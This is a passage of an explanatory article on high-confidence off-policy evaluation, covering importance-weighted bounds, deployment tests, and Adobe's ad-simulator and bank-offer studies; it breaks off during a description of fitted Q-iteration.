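# Real-world deployments of high-confidence off-policy evaluation

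## How recorded data can certify a policy before it is used

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for judging a new decision rule from records produced under an older one. The methods calculate a number that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, lies below the new rule's true average performance. If that number exceeds the current rule's average performance, it gives a reason to switch before anyone has tried the new rule.

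A company that picks the advertisement each visitor sees may have millions of records from its current rule and a proposal for a better one. A clinic that sets drug doses may be in the same position. Either could try the new rule on people, but a bad rule would lose the company money or harm the clinic's patients. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes evaluation from records as most valuable where a controlled experiment would be impractical or unethical. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) stated the problem, with digital marketing as the main application. Earlier methods for sequences of decisions could predict a new rule's performance from old records, but gave no indication of how wrong the prediction might be.

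A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. "Show ad A to half of all visitors" is a policy, and so is a dosing table, which gives one dose a probability of 1. The *logging policy* is the one that was in use when the data was recorded, and the *candidate policy* is the new one being evaluated. A *reward* is a number attached to a step, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations, actions and rewards for one user, student, patient or day. The *return* is the total reward of one trajectory, sometimes with rewards discounted so that they count for less the later they come.

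*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a candidate policy's average return from data recorded under another policy. The result may be a point estimate, which is a single best guess, or a *lower confidence bound*, which lies below the true average return with a chosen probability.

### Weighting the records

The records contain the outcomes of the logging policy's actions, but the candidate policy would often have acted differently. Evaluators correct for this by giving more weight to trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the logging policy, and less to those it would produce less often.

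The probability of a trajectory under any policy is a product of two kinds of factor. Some are the policy's own action probabilities, which the company can look up. The rest belong to the world (how a visitor reacts, how a patient's blood sugar moves) and nobody knows them. They are the same whichever policy is running, though, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other. Write $\pi_c$ for the candidate, $\pi_l$ for the logging policy, and $a_t$ and $s_t$ for the action and situation at step $t$ of a trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ steps. The *importance weight* is then

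$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_c)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_l)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Multiplying the return $R(\tau)$ by this weight gives the importance-weighted return. Its average under the logging policy equals the candidate's average return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_l}[wR]=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_l)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_c)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_l)}\,R(\tau)$$

$$=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_c)\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[R].$$

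So the estimate is unbiased, and it needs no model of visitors or patients.

An unbiased estimate of a policy's value can still be unreliable when there is little data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas's (2015) doctoral dissertation, gives an example on a four-by-four grid, where a logging policy moved at random for up to 100 steps. Over 500,000 trajectories, the weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matched the candidate's true value to three decimals. Yet about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68, though no actual return can exceed 1. An estimate from only a few of these trajectories would usually be far too low and occasionally far too high.

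Two variants of the estimator aim to reduce its variance. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, because later actions cannot change an earlier reward. It often has lower variance, but not always. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step example where its variance is about 0.24, against 0.12 for the plain version. Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns and usually makes it much less variable, but it also biases the estimate towards the logging policy's value. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the recorded return.

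### The deployment test

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned the bound into a decision rule. The user picks an acceptable chance of error, written $\delta$, such as 5%, and a *baseline*, the performance that the candidate must beat, usually that of the policy now running. The *deployment test* releases the candidate only if the lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds the baseline. Otherwise the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in use. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, recommends nearly the same test, called a deployment gate, and advises collecting more data or keeping the current policy when the confidence interval is wide.

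A candidate policy may fail the test only because there are too few records, or because the recorded actions differ too much from those the candidate would take, so a failure is not evidence that the candidate is worse.

Testing several candidate policies on the same data can invalidate the guarantee. If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly passing at least one policy can be as high as 10% with two policies and 100% with twenty. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one fifth of the trajectories to search for a promising candidate and the other four fifths to test that policy once.

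The 95% confidence level describes the procedure that produces the bound. If the procedure were repeated many times with fresh data, at least 95% of the bounds would lie below the new policy's true value. Thomas warns against reading a single bound of 0.8 as a 95% probability that the new policy will reach 0.8, because the policy's true value is fixed and either exceeds 0.8 or does not.

### Three ways to compute the bound

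All three methods below start from the same $n$ importance-weighted returns, $X_1,\dots,X_n$, with sample mean $\bar X$. They differ in how much they subtract from that mean.

Hoeffding's inequality needs to know only that every $X_i$ lies between 0 and some maximum $b$. The lower bound is

$$\bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is an *exact bound*, meaning it holds at any sample size, provided the recorded data meet its stated assumptions. It holds for every distribution on that range, including the worst one, which makes it loose. The subtracted term grows in proportion to $b$, the largest possible weighted return, even if no weighted return in the data comes near it.

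Student's t-test uses the spread that the data actually show. With $\hat\sigma$ for the sample standard deviation, the bound is

$$\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where the multiplier $t$ comes from Student's distribution and is about 1.645 for a 95% bound on a large sample. The formula treats the sample mean as normally distributed. By the central limit theorem that becomes true as $n$ grows, but it is rarely quite true at any given $n$. The t-test therefore gives an *approximate bound*, which is tighter than an exact one but can fail more often than stated.

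The bootstrap is approximate too. It treats the recorded data as if they were the unknown distribution. A computer draws $n$ trajectories from the records with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the estimate on this sample. It repeats this about 2,000 times and sorts the results. In the simplest version, the value that 5% of them fall below is the 95% lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use a refined version called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which adjusts for skewed data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) explains that the method has strong guarantees as the sample grows without limit but none for a finite sample, because the records may not represent the distribution they came from. Resampling cannot produce a trajectory that is missing from the records. The method's advantage is data efficiency, which Hanna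 and colleagues credit it with improving by an order of magnitude over exact inequalities.

Thomas tested how often the approximate bounds fail by computing 95% lower bounds a million times on samples of 5 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution, with a known mean. The bounds from two exact inequalities built for variables without a known maximum never exceeded the true mean, so they were far more cautious than necessary. The t-test's bound exceeded the mean less than 5% of the time on small samples and close to 5% on larger ones. BCa's error rate stayed slightly above 5%. However, his gamma distribution has a skewness of about 1.4, while the weighted click in the small example below has a skewness of about 6 and products of many weights are far more skewed still, so these results don't establish how often the bounds would fail on such data.

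### One decision: two ads

Suppose a website shows ad A to half of its visitors and ad B to the other half. Visitors click on A 5% of the time and on B 3% of the time, so the logging policy's value is 0.04 clicks per visit, which is the baseline. The candidate policy would show A to 90% of visitors and B to the rest. Its true value is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.048, a gain of 0.008, but the website's operator does not know this and has only the recorded data.

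A visit where the visitor saw A gets the weight 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and a visit where the visitor saw B gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Each weighted click is therefore 1.8, 0.2 or, most of the time, 0. The weighted clicks have a mean of 0.048 and a standard deviation of about 0.28.

If we assume for simplicity that the sample mean equals the true value and the baseline is known exactly, a 95% lower bound from the normal distribution, which is what the t-test amounts to on a large sample, exceeds the baseline once 1.645 × 0.28 / √n falls below 0.008. This takes about 3,350 visits, and the bootstrap would need a similar number. Hoeffding's inequality with $b$ = 1.8 needs about 75,800 visits, over twenty times as many.

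Exactness accounts for only part of that gap. Thomas also reviews an exact inequality by Maurer and Pontil that uses the sample variance, and in this example its lower bound would exceed the baseline at roughly 12,700 visits. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, so its bound is loose when most of the values are zero.

The figure of 3,350 visits assumes that the sample mean equals the true value. The sample mean falls below the true value about half the time, so a website with 3,350 visits would have only an even chance of passing the test. It would need about 7,700 visits for an 80% chance.

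A direct trial of the candidate would have needed about 1,930 visits to clear the baseline, by the same normal calculation. Evaluating from the records thus takes 1.7 times as much data here, a small drawback when the data already exist. The ratio depends heavily on the logging policy. If it had shown A to only 10% of visitors, each visit with A would carry a weight of 9, and clearing the same margin of 0.008 would take about 17,000 visits. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how a firm should choose its logging policy with later evaluation in mind. They find that concentrating on high-reward actions reduces variance but risks gathering too little data on actions that a later candidate may take.

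*Effective sample size* puts this loss into one number: how many equally weighted trajectories would carry as much information as the weighted data. The usual formula, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces to Kong (1992), is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The weights average 1, so on a large sample this is roughly $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. In the two-ad example, the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, so 3,350 recorded visits are equivalent to about 2,040 visits under the candidate. That is close to the 1,930 visits a direct trial would need.

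### Twenty decisions in a row

If each user visits twenty times, with a choice of ad at every visit, the ads already seen may affect later clicks. In that case, each user's whole trajectory must be weighted by the product of its twenty per-visit weights. The largest possible weight is 1.8 to the power 20, about 127,000, and the mean squared weight is 1.64 to the power 20, about 20,000. The effective sample size is roughly the number of users divided by 20,000, so records from a million users carry about as much information as records from fifty users under the candidate policy.

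A user who saw each ad ten times gets a weight of about 0.00004 and contributes almost nothing to the estimate. The candidate would show A at all twenty visits to 12% of its users, whereas the logging policy does so for one user in a million. If return is clicks per visit, so that the gain is still 0.008, the normal bound would need about four million users. Even then, around an eighth of the candidate's estimated value would come from about four people, too few to justify assuming a normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 380 trillion users.

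Thomas and colleagues published a similar example, using 100,000 trajectories of twenty steps from a simplified version of mountain car, a standard simulated driving task. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity known to lie between 0 and 1. Their own exact bound, which cuts off large weights, gave 0.154.

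Thomas describes an even harder case on his grid. The candidate policy would produce one particular trajectory about half the time, but that trajectory's probability under the logging policy was about 10⁻⁴⁷. After four million trajectories, his steadier estimators still gave values close to the logging policy's value of about 0.90, while the candidate's was 0.97.

Effective sample size is best treated as a diagnostic that gives some warning of such trouble. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises reporting it together with the upper quantiles of the weights. It can mislead when data are scarce, because the formula never gives less than 1 and cannot account for heavily weighted trajectories that are missing from the records. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) adds that the number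 is itself random, which makes it hard to derive a bound from it.

More sophisticated weighting helps only in some cases. Liu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the variance of the plain estimator grows exponentially with trajectory length, while the alternatives can reduce this to quadratic growth in favourable cases. However, *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of per-decision importance sampling can grow like 2 to the power of the number of steps, and that weighted importance sampling can need on the order of that many trajectories to shrink its error by just a constant factor.

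Part of the difficulty comes from the problem itself, and no estimator can avoid it. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs two worlds in which the same candidate policy has a value of 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. The true states are hidden, and the logging policy acts partly on its memory of earlier steps, though it gives every action a probability of at least 1/6. By the paper's formula, any method needs at least about 21,000 trajectories to estimate the value to within 1/8 with 95% reliability when trajectories have twenty steps, and about four billion when they have fifty. These are worst cases built for a proof, but they show that a better estimator alone cannot make long sequences easy in general.

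### What the certificate assumes

Even an exact bound is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold. The most basic assumption is that the logging probabilities are known. Kuzborskij and colleagues assume this because a practitioner usually knows the system's current policy and can query it. That is reasonable for software. But if the website's server had shown A to 60% of visitors while the analyst assumed 50%, the weighted average would settle at 0.056 instead of 0.048. That error is larger than the whole gain, and more data would not reduce it. A doctor's probabilities have to be estimated, and the errors can be worse if the doctor acted on something the chart does not record.

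Every action that the candidate might take must also be possible under the logging policy, a condition called overlap, positivity or common support. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) states that if the logging policy never takes an action in some situation, no number of trajectories reveals what reward would follow. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) notes that weak overlap, where the condition is barely met, inflates the variance of weighted estimates, as happened with the weight of 9 above.

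Thomas proves that when returns cannot be negative, missing actions make the plain weighted average err on the low side. An exact lower bound based on that average therefore stays valid but becomes looser.

The three methods also need independent trajectories. If a website records one person's visits under several identities, it will overcount its independent trajectories, and its bounds will be too tight.

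Finally, the bound is reliable only if the future resembles the past. Thomas gives the example of a treatment policy evaluated on records from before some bacteria became resistant to one of the drugs. The bound would be too optimistic about that drug, and nothing in the data would show it. Advertising changes faster than most fields, and Thomas and colleagues mention that firms commonly retrain their ad policies every day for this reason. They reasonably conclude that when conditions are changing, assuming a large sample's mean is normally distributed may be a minor error compared with assuming that conditions are fixed, so insisting on an exact bound may help little.

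The certificate also covers only the average result, so a certified policy can still make things worse for some people. Suppose a fifth of the website's visitors dislike A, clicking on it 1% of the time and on B 7% of the time, while the other visitors' clicks keep the overall rates at 5% and 3% as before. The candidate should still pass the test because it raises the average click rate from 4% to 4.8%, but for that fifth of visitors the rate falls from 4% to 1.6%. This hardly matters for ads, but a medical policy that improves the average outcome could likewise harm a group of patients.

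### Three levels of evidence

Published applications differ in how far they went, and it is easy to mistake one kind of result for another.

Some researchers tried the new policy only on a simulator, a program that imitates users or patients. Unlike in real life, they could run the policy as often as needed to learn its true value almost exactly, then count how often the bound was wrong. The results apply to real people only as far as the simulator resembles them.

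Other studies evaluated the policy only on real records. These records include the irregularities of real behaviour, but nobody observed how the candidate policy would have performed, so any bound or estimate based on the records remains an untested prediction.

In the remaining cases, people used the new policy. The best evidence from these cases is a *live test*, a randomised comparison of policies on real users, students or patients. Without randomisation, a change in results after the switch may have some other cause. At every level, it also matters whether people chose the policy using a lower confidence bound or a point estimate, since a point estimate can be high merely because a few heavily weighted trajectories happened to turn out well.

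## Ad targeting tested on an Adobe simulator

Advertising was the first application of these methods. Thomas and two colleagues published *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* in February 2015 and *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that July. All three worked with Adobe, whose software chooses ads on many other companies' websites. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* describes how to evaluate a candidate policy that another algorithm supplies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* also describes how to search for the candidate.

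Both papers tested their methods on simulated visitors. In the evaluation paper, "deployed" means that the candidate ran only in a simulator that Adobe had fitted to a client's data. Candidates passed or failed based on a lower confidence bound rather than a point estimate.

### Capping the weighted returns

Over twenty decisions, the largest possible weighted return is so large that it makes Hoeffding's bound useless. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by capping the weighted returns. They pick a cap $c$ and replace each weighted return $X_i$ with

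$$Y_i=\min(X_i,c).$$

Returns and weights are never negative here, so every $Y_i$ lies between 0 and $c$. Capping never raises an average, so a lower bound on the true mean of the capped returns is also a lower bound on the candidate's true value. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes that this argument does not work for upper bounds, because an upper bound on the capped mean does not limit how high the uncapped mean might be.

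The next step is to apply Maurer and Pontil's inequality, also called the empirical Bernstein bound, to the capped returns. With $\bar Y$ for their sample mean and $V$ for their sample variance, the lower bound is

$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The first subtracted term depends on how much the capped returns vary. The last term allows for rare large values that the sample may have missed, and it depends on the cap instead of the largest possible weighted return. The bound is exact. The full theorem lets each trajectory have its own cap, so a company can pool records from several logging policies.

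A high cap $c$ makes the last term large, and a low one discards too much of the candidate's real value. The cap must also be chosen without using the trajectories that go into the bound. Thomas explains that otherwise the capped returns are no longer independent and Maurer and Pontil's inequality does not apply. An earlier clipping method from Bing chose its threshold from the same data it used to compute the bound, so its bound is only approximate.

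The evaluation paper therefore uses one twentieth of the trajectories to choose the cap. It uses their mean and variance to predict the bound each possible cap would give on the rest, picks the cap with the highest prediction, and then computes the actual bound on the remaining trajectories. A poor choice of cap makes the bound looser but cannot make it invalid. The authors call their scheme ad hoc, and Kuzborskij and colleagues describe tuning such thresholds as a hard problem that lacks good practical solutions.

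The 100,000 mountain-car trajectories described earlier, whose weighted returns averaged 0.191, show how much the cap matters.

| Inequality | Extreme value it depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Capped returns | the cap, $c$ | 0.154 |
| Anderson | largest weighted return observed, about 316 | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil, no cap | largest possible, divided by about $n$ | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | largest possible, divided by $\sqrt n$ | −5,831,000 |

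The best cap for these data was around 100, which reduced the last term of the formula from about 130,000 to about 0.009. Anderson's inequality does fairly well because it uses the whole sorted sample and needs no maximum beyond the largest value observed. However, it requires all the trajectories to come from a single logging policy, and it tends to be loose when the data have no long tail.

The capped bound can still be too loose to be useful. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) tested it on another control problem with five different caps and kept the best result, which favors the bound more than the theorem permits. The bound was still slightly below zero at all six sample sizes. The paper's own method reached 0.85 on the same relative scale, but it requires a policy's value to change smoothly from one situation to the next. According to the paper, a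 tight capped bound can require ten million trajectories.

### The advertising test

Adobe Target, the product behind the test, chooses ads using the data it has on each visitor. Such systems usually treat each ad as a separate decision and try to maximise the chance of an immediate click. Adobe's researchers wanted to maximise a user's total clicks over many visits, so each user's history becomes a trajectory, and evaluating a policy involves long products of importance weights.

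The data came from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. Adobe used a proprietary tool to build a simulator from the data, so outsiders cannot check how well it imitates the real visitors. The simulator describes a user with 31 numbers. At each of 20 decisions, the policy chooses between two classes of ads, the user clicks or doesn't, and the numbers change. The return is the total number of clicks, without discounting.

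A policy that picks either class with equal probability gets a click on about 0.38% of decisions, so more than nine in ten trajectories contain no clicks. The baseline is the logging policy's value, about 0.0765 clicks per user. The candidate policy, which came from an in-house learning algorithm, had a true value of about 0.086. Thomas and colleagues measured both values by running each policy on a million simulated users.

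| Trajectories | Ad decisions | 95% lower bound, clicks per user | Certified gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 40 million | 0.077 | 0.7% |
| 5 million | 100 million | 0.0803 | 5% |
| 6 million, the last million from the candidate | 120 million | 0.081 (printed as 0.81) | 6% |
| True value | | 0.086 | 12% |

The authors thought the first margin might be too small to justify the cost of switching policies, so they generated another three million trajectories with the logging policy. They then ran the candidate on a million simulated users and recomputed the bound. The paper prints the new bound as 0.81, evidently a typo for 0.081, since 0.81 would be more than nine times the candidate's true value.

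The bound certified a true gain of about 12% as a gain of under 1% with two million trajectories and about 5% with five million. The distance from the bound to the true value shrank from 0.009 to 0.0057, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. If that continued, certifying a gain of 10% would take nearly 50 million trajectories. The older inequalities did worse. Hoeffding's never gave a bound above −22 clicks per user, even with 20 million trajectories.

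Even the 0.7% is uncertain. The bound exceeds the baseline by only 0.0005, and the baseline is itself an estimate from a million simulated users, with a standard error of about 0.0003 if clicks are nearly independent. The bounds also varied across ten repetitions of the experiment, with a standard deviation of up to 0.002. The candidate therefore starts to pass the deployment test at about two million trajectories, and some repetitions at that size may well have failed.

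Adding data and recomputing the bound each time it is too low also raises the chance of error, because each new bound could be wrong. If the company would have switched after either of the first two bounds, its chance of wrongly switching could be as high as 10% instead of 5%. This did no harm here because the candidate was better, but a company following the same procedure should allow for it.

A direct trial would need about 2,600 users to show that the candidate beats the baseline. This estimate uses the same normal calculation as the two-ad example and again treats clicks as nearly independent. The evaluation from records took almost 800 times as many users, partly because it weights twenty decisions in a row and partly because it requires an exact bound.

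The evaluation paper presents two million trajectories as a modest amount, citing the site's several hundred thousand visitors per day. Each trajectory contains 20 ad decisions, so two million trajectories contain 40 million decisions. With 300,000 visitors a day and one ad decision per visitor, collecting that many would take more than four months, not the week or so that the visitor count suggests. The 100 million decisions behind the 5% figure would take eleven months. Showing several ads per visit would shorten these times.

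A full trajectory also requires a user who reaches twenty decisions, and more traffic would not solve that problem. Thomas later reported that few visitors to another large company's website returned more than ten times. If collecting the data takes most of a year, it also becomes hard to defend the assumption that visitors behave the same way throughout.

### Why the candidate needs fresh test data

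Unlike the method in the evaluation paper, which is given a candidate policy, the algorithm in the improvement paper has to find one. In preliminary experiments, Thomas tried the obvious approach of computing a lower bound for every policy under consideration and releasing the one with the highest bound, but it approved bad policies far too often.

In any set of records, a few users will have clicked on unlikely ads by chance, and a policy that happens to favour those ads for those users will look good. A computer search through a great many policies tends to pick the ones that look good for this reason.

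This is why Thomas and colleagues search only on the training data, one fifth of the trajectories, and keep the rest for a single test. Since the test data do not influence the choice of candidate, the guarantee holds however the search was done. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 alternative that smooths the weights with a logarithm and gives bounds that remain valid when the same data are used to select the policy.

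For each policy it considers, the algorithm uses the training data to predict the lower bound that the test data will give. If the predicted bound is above the baseline, the policy is expected to pass the test, and its score is its estimated return. Otherwise its score is the predicted bound. The search therefore returns the policy with the highest estimated return among those expected to pass or, if there are none, the policy with the highest predicted bound.

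With few trajectories, this still tends to find policies that look excellent on the training data and then fail the test. The authors' remedy is to keep the candidate close to the current policy by mixing the two:

$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}=\alpha\,\pi_{\text{new}}+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{current}}.$$

If the current policy takes an action 40% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the mixed policy must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a policy on most of the training data and checking it on the rest. Mixing also limits the weights. In this example, each occurrence of that action can multiply a trajectory's weight by at most 1.75.

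The authors call an algorithm safe if its probability of releasing a policy worse than the baseline is at most $\delta$. Thomas points out that this guarantee is weaker than it seems. An algorithm that ignores the data, returns "no solution found" 95% of the time and returns a terrible policy the other 5% is safe for $\delta = 0.05$, yet every policy it releases is bad. So a policy released by a safe algorithm does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good. If most of the candidates that a company tests are bad, much more than 5% of those that pass may be bad too.

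### Repeating the test with Daedalus

A company will usually want to keep improving its policy, so Thomas and colleagues put the procedure into a loop called Daedalus. In each round, the company runs the most promising approved policy on a new batch of users, adding one fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set. The algorithm then searches for a candidate policy and tests it. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy approved so far, Daedalus adds it to the approved list and discards the test data.

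The old test data are discarded because they indirectly influence the next candidate policy. They determined which policy was approved, that policy produced the next batch of records, and those records shape the next candidate. Testing that candidate on the old data would be a mild form of using the same evidence to choose a hypothesis and to test it.

The authors nevertheless recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the test data. Its test set grows every round, so its bounds become tighter. However, the weighted returns are no longer proven to be unbiased for each new candidate, so the exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. Daedalus2 also uses test data to estimate which approved policy is best. The authors argue that these influences are small, since old results affect a new candidate only indirectly, and that the caution built into the exact bound should far outweigh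 them. This is plausible but unproven, and all their experiments with the loop used Daedalus2.

Even the original Daedalus guarantees an error rate of at most $\delta$ only for each round. For the probability of approving at least one policy worse than the baseline over $k$ rounds, the improvement paper gives an upper bound of $\min\{1,2\delta\}$. This cannot be right in general, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The union bound adds the chances of error in each round and gives $\min\{1,k\delta\}$, which matches the printed formula only for two rounds. With $\delta$ at 5%, the bound for ten rounds is 50%, not the 10% given by the printed formula.

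Thomas (2017) made this correction in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* after a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, spotted the mistake. Thomas added that the true rate may be lower. If the rounds were independent, the figure for ten rounds would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, but the rounds share training data and nobody had shown that this formula applies. A company that wants at most a 5% chance of error over ten rounds can allow a 0.5% chance in each round. By the formula for the capped bound, each test would then need about 62% more data to give the same bound.

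### Results on a second company's simulator

The improvement paper's ad simulator used data from a Fortune 20 company and was otherwise almost identical to the first. Thomas and colleagues ran Daedalus2 on it ten times with each type of bound, and the policies improved within 3,000 simulated users. The bootstrap needed the least data, followed by the t-test and then the exact bound.

None of the ten trials approved a policy worse than the baseline. But ten trials are too few to estimate the error rate well. Even if the true rate were 26%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors in ten trials. The mountain car experiment provides better evidence, with 100 trials and an error rate below 0.6% for every type of bound. That rate is also far below what the formal guarantee allows. In the ad experiment, batches of at most 500 users mean at least six rounds, and the union bound over six rounds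 allows a 30% chance of error.

How could a few thousand users be enough, when the evaluation paper needed two million? Several things changed at once:

- The search looked for policies that it expected to pass the test, whereas the evaluation paper tested a single policy from another algorithm.
- There was probably much more to gain. The paper plots normalised returns on a scale from 0.06 to 0.2, which leaves room for improvements far above 12%. The data needed fall roughly with the square of the gain, so a gain ten times as large needs about a hundredth of the data.
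- The loop collected new records with better policies, which are more informative about policies that are better still. On mountain car with 200 trajectories and an approximate bound, a single search and test reached an average normalised return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86.
- Clicks may have been more common. If 0.06 is the share of ads that users clicked on, it is about sixteen times the rate in the first simulator.

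Thomas's dissertation supports the last explanation. It again uses a Fortune 20 company's data, this time in a simulator with 10 features and 10 decisions per user. The normalised return in this simulator equals the click rate, which starts at about 0.27%. The Daedalus2 experiments on this simulator run to 100,000 users in batches of 25,000, an amount that Thomas equates with a week of data from a small company. He also writes that a single search with the bootstrap could improve the policy from as few as 1,000 trajectories, although the smallest sample in the accompanying chart is 10,000.

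The dissertation also repeats the evaluation of a fixed candidate, using the exact capped bound on 100,000 trajectories. The baseline click rate was 0.432%, the lower bound on the candidate's rate was 0.447%, and the candidate's true rate was 0.496%. So the test certified a gain of about 3% when the true gain was about 15%. Relative to the baseline, the gap between the bound and the true rate was about the same as in the evaluation paper, which used two million trajectories, 20 times as many.

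Shorter trajectories probably account for most of this saving. If each decision contributes equally, the mean squared weight for twenty decisions is the square of that for ten. Thomas had also switched to a less variable form of importance weighting, and 10% of the records came from a policy that chose between the two ad classes at random, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. At ten decisions each, 100,000 trajectories contain only a million ad decisions, which a site with hundreds of thousands of daily visitors could collect in days if enough of them come back ten times.

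Thomas's preferred approximate method combines the bootstrap with a form of weighted importance sampling, whose estimates are biased toward the logging policy's value when data are scarce. In his grid experiments, when the candidate was worse than the logging policy and samples were small, the method's lower bound exceeded the candidate's true value much more than 5% of the time. The bound rarely exceeded the logging policy's value, so a deployment test using that value as the baseline would still have rejected most of these candidates. With a lower baseline, the bias could lead the test to accept a bad policy.

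The simulators also satisfy the method's assumptions by design, since the logging probabilities are known, the users are independent and their behaviour never changes. Thomas deliberately leaves out complications found on real websites, where many users' trajectories overlap in time and nobody can tell when one has ended, because a user may return after any length of time.

Thomas reports that in 2015 researchers at Adobe were evaluating new policies with charts of the lower bound at every confidence level, and were working to transfer the technology to the Adobe Target product team. He gives no results from live visitors. The same group later tested its methods on bank customers' records.

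## Offers on two bank websites

In two 2015 papers, Adobe's researchers moved from simulated visitors to real customers' records. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, is the main paper and uses data from two banks. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization*, covers only the first bank. At each visit, the bank's website showed the customer one of several offers, and a click counted as a reward of 1. The researchers used lower confidence bounds to choose and evaluate new policies, but neither paper reports a live test.

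| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 7 | 12 |
| Recorded visits | about 200,000 | 4 million |
| Visits with a randomly chosen offer | about 20,000 | 250,000 |

The first bank's data cover one month of a campaign. At both banks, the website assigned each new customer to either random offers or a targeting strategy for the rest of the campaign, so each trajectory comes from a single logging policy.

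The researchers calculated bounds only from the visits where the offer was chosen at random. Each of the seven offers then had a known probability of 1/7, so the importance weights are exact and every kind of customer sees every offer. A targeting strategy that always shows certain customers the same offer leaves no record of how they would respond to the others. The visits without random offers, about 90% at the first bank and 94% at the second, could therefore help to train a policy but not to certify it.

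Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so most trajectories contain a single decision. This makes evaluation much easier than on Adobe's simulator, where every trajectory had twenty decisions. It also leaves little evidence about how one offer affects a customer's later visits, which the researchers most wanted to learn.

### Clicks per visit and clicks per visitor

Advertisers usually measure a policy by its click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of visits. Theocharous and colleagues argue for dividing the clicks by the number of visitors instead and call the result life-time value.

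They illustrate the difference with two invented policies. Under the first, nobody returns and half of the visitors click, so clicks per visit and clicks per visitor both equal 0.5. Under the second, four visitors make 17 visits and click six times, which gives 0.35 clicks per visit (6/17) and 1.5 clicks per visitor (6/4). The second policy looks worse by the usual measure, clicks per visit, yet it earns three times as many clicks per visitor. A carmaker might see this pattern if its website showed a finance offer and a service deal first, and a discount only on a later visit.

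The two measures can disagree because a policy influences how often customers return. Importance weighting can account for this effect because the probability that a customer returns is one of the unknown factors that cancel out.

At the banks, however, the two measures could not differ much under the policies that produced the data. If 5% of visits are repeat visits, 100 visits come from about 95 people, and clicks per visitor exceed clicks per visit by about 5%. The researchers also discounted later clicks by a factor of 0.9 per visit, which narrows the gap further. At the first bank, "life-time" meant one month. A policy that brought many more customers back could widen the gap, but the invented example has more than four visits per person.

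### Choosing a policy with the bound

The researchers built two kinds of policy from the targeted visits. One, the greedy policy, aims for an immediate click. For each offer, they trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the chance of a click from features such as the customer's location, income and earlier clicks. They kept only the most informative 20% of the features. In the companion paper, Theocharous and colleagues report that without this selection their policies did no better than random choice.

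The long-term policy comes from fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that learns to predict future rewards as well as immediate ones. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the predicted total of discounted clicks after showing offer $a$ in situation $s$. The algorithm starts from the greedy policy's forests and repeatedly trains new ones to predict

$$y_t=r_t+0.9\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a),$$

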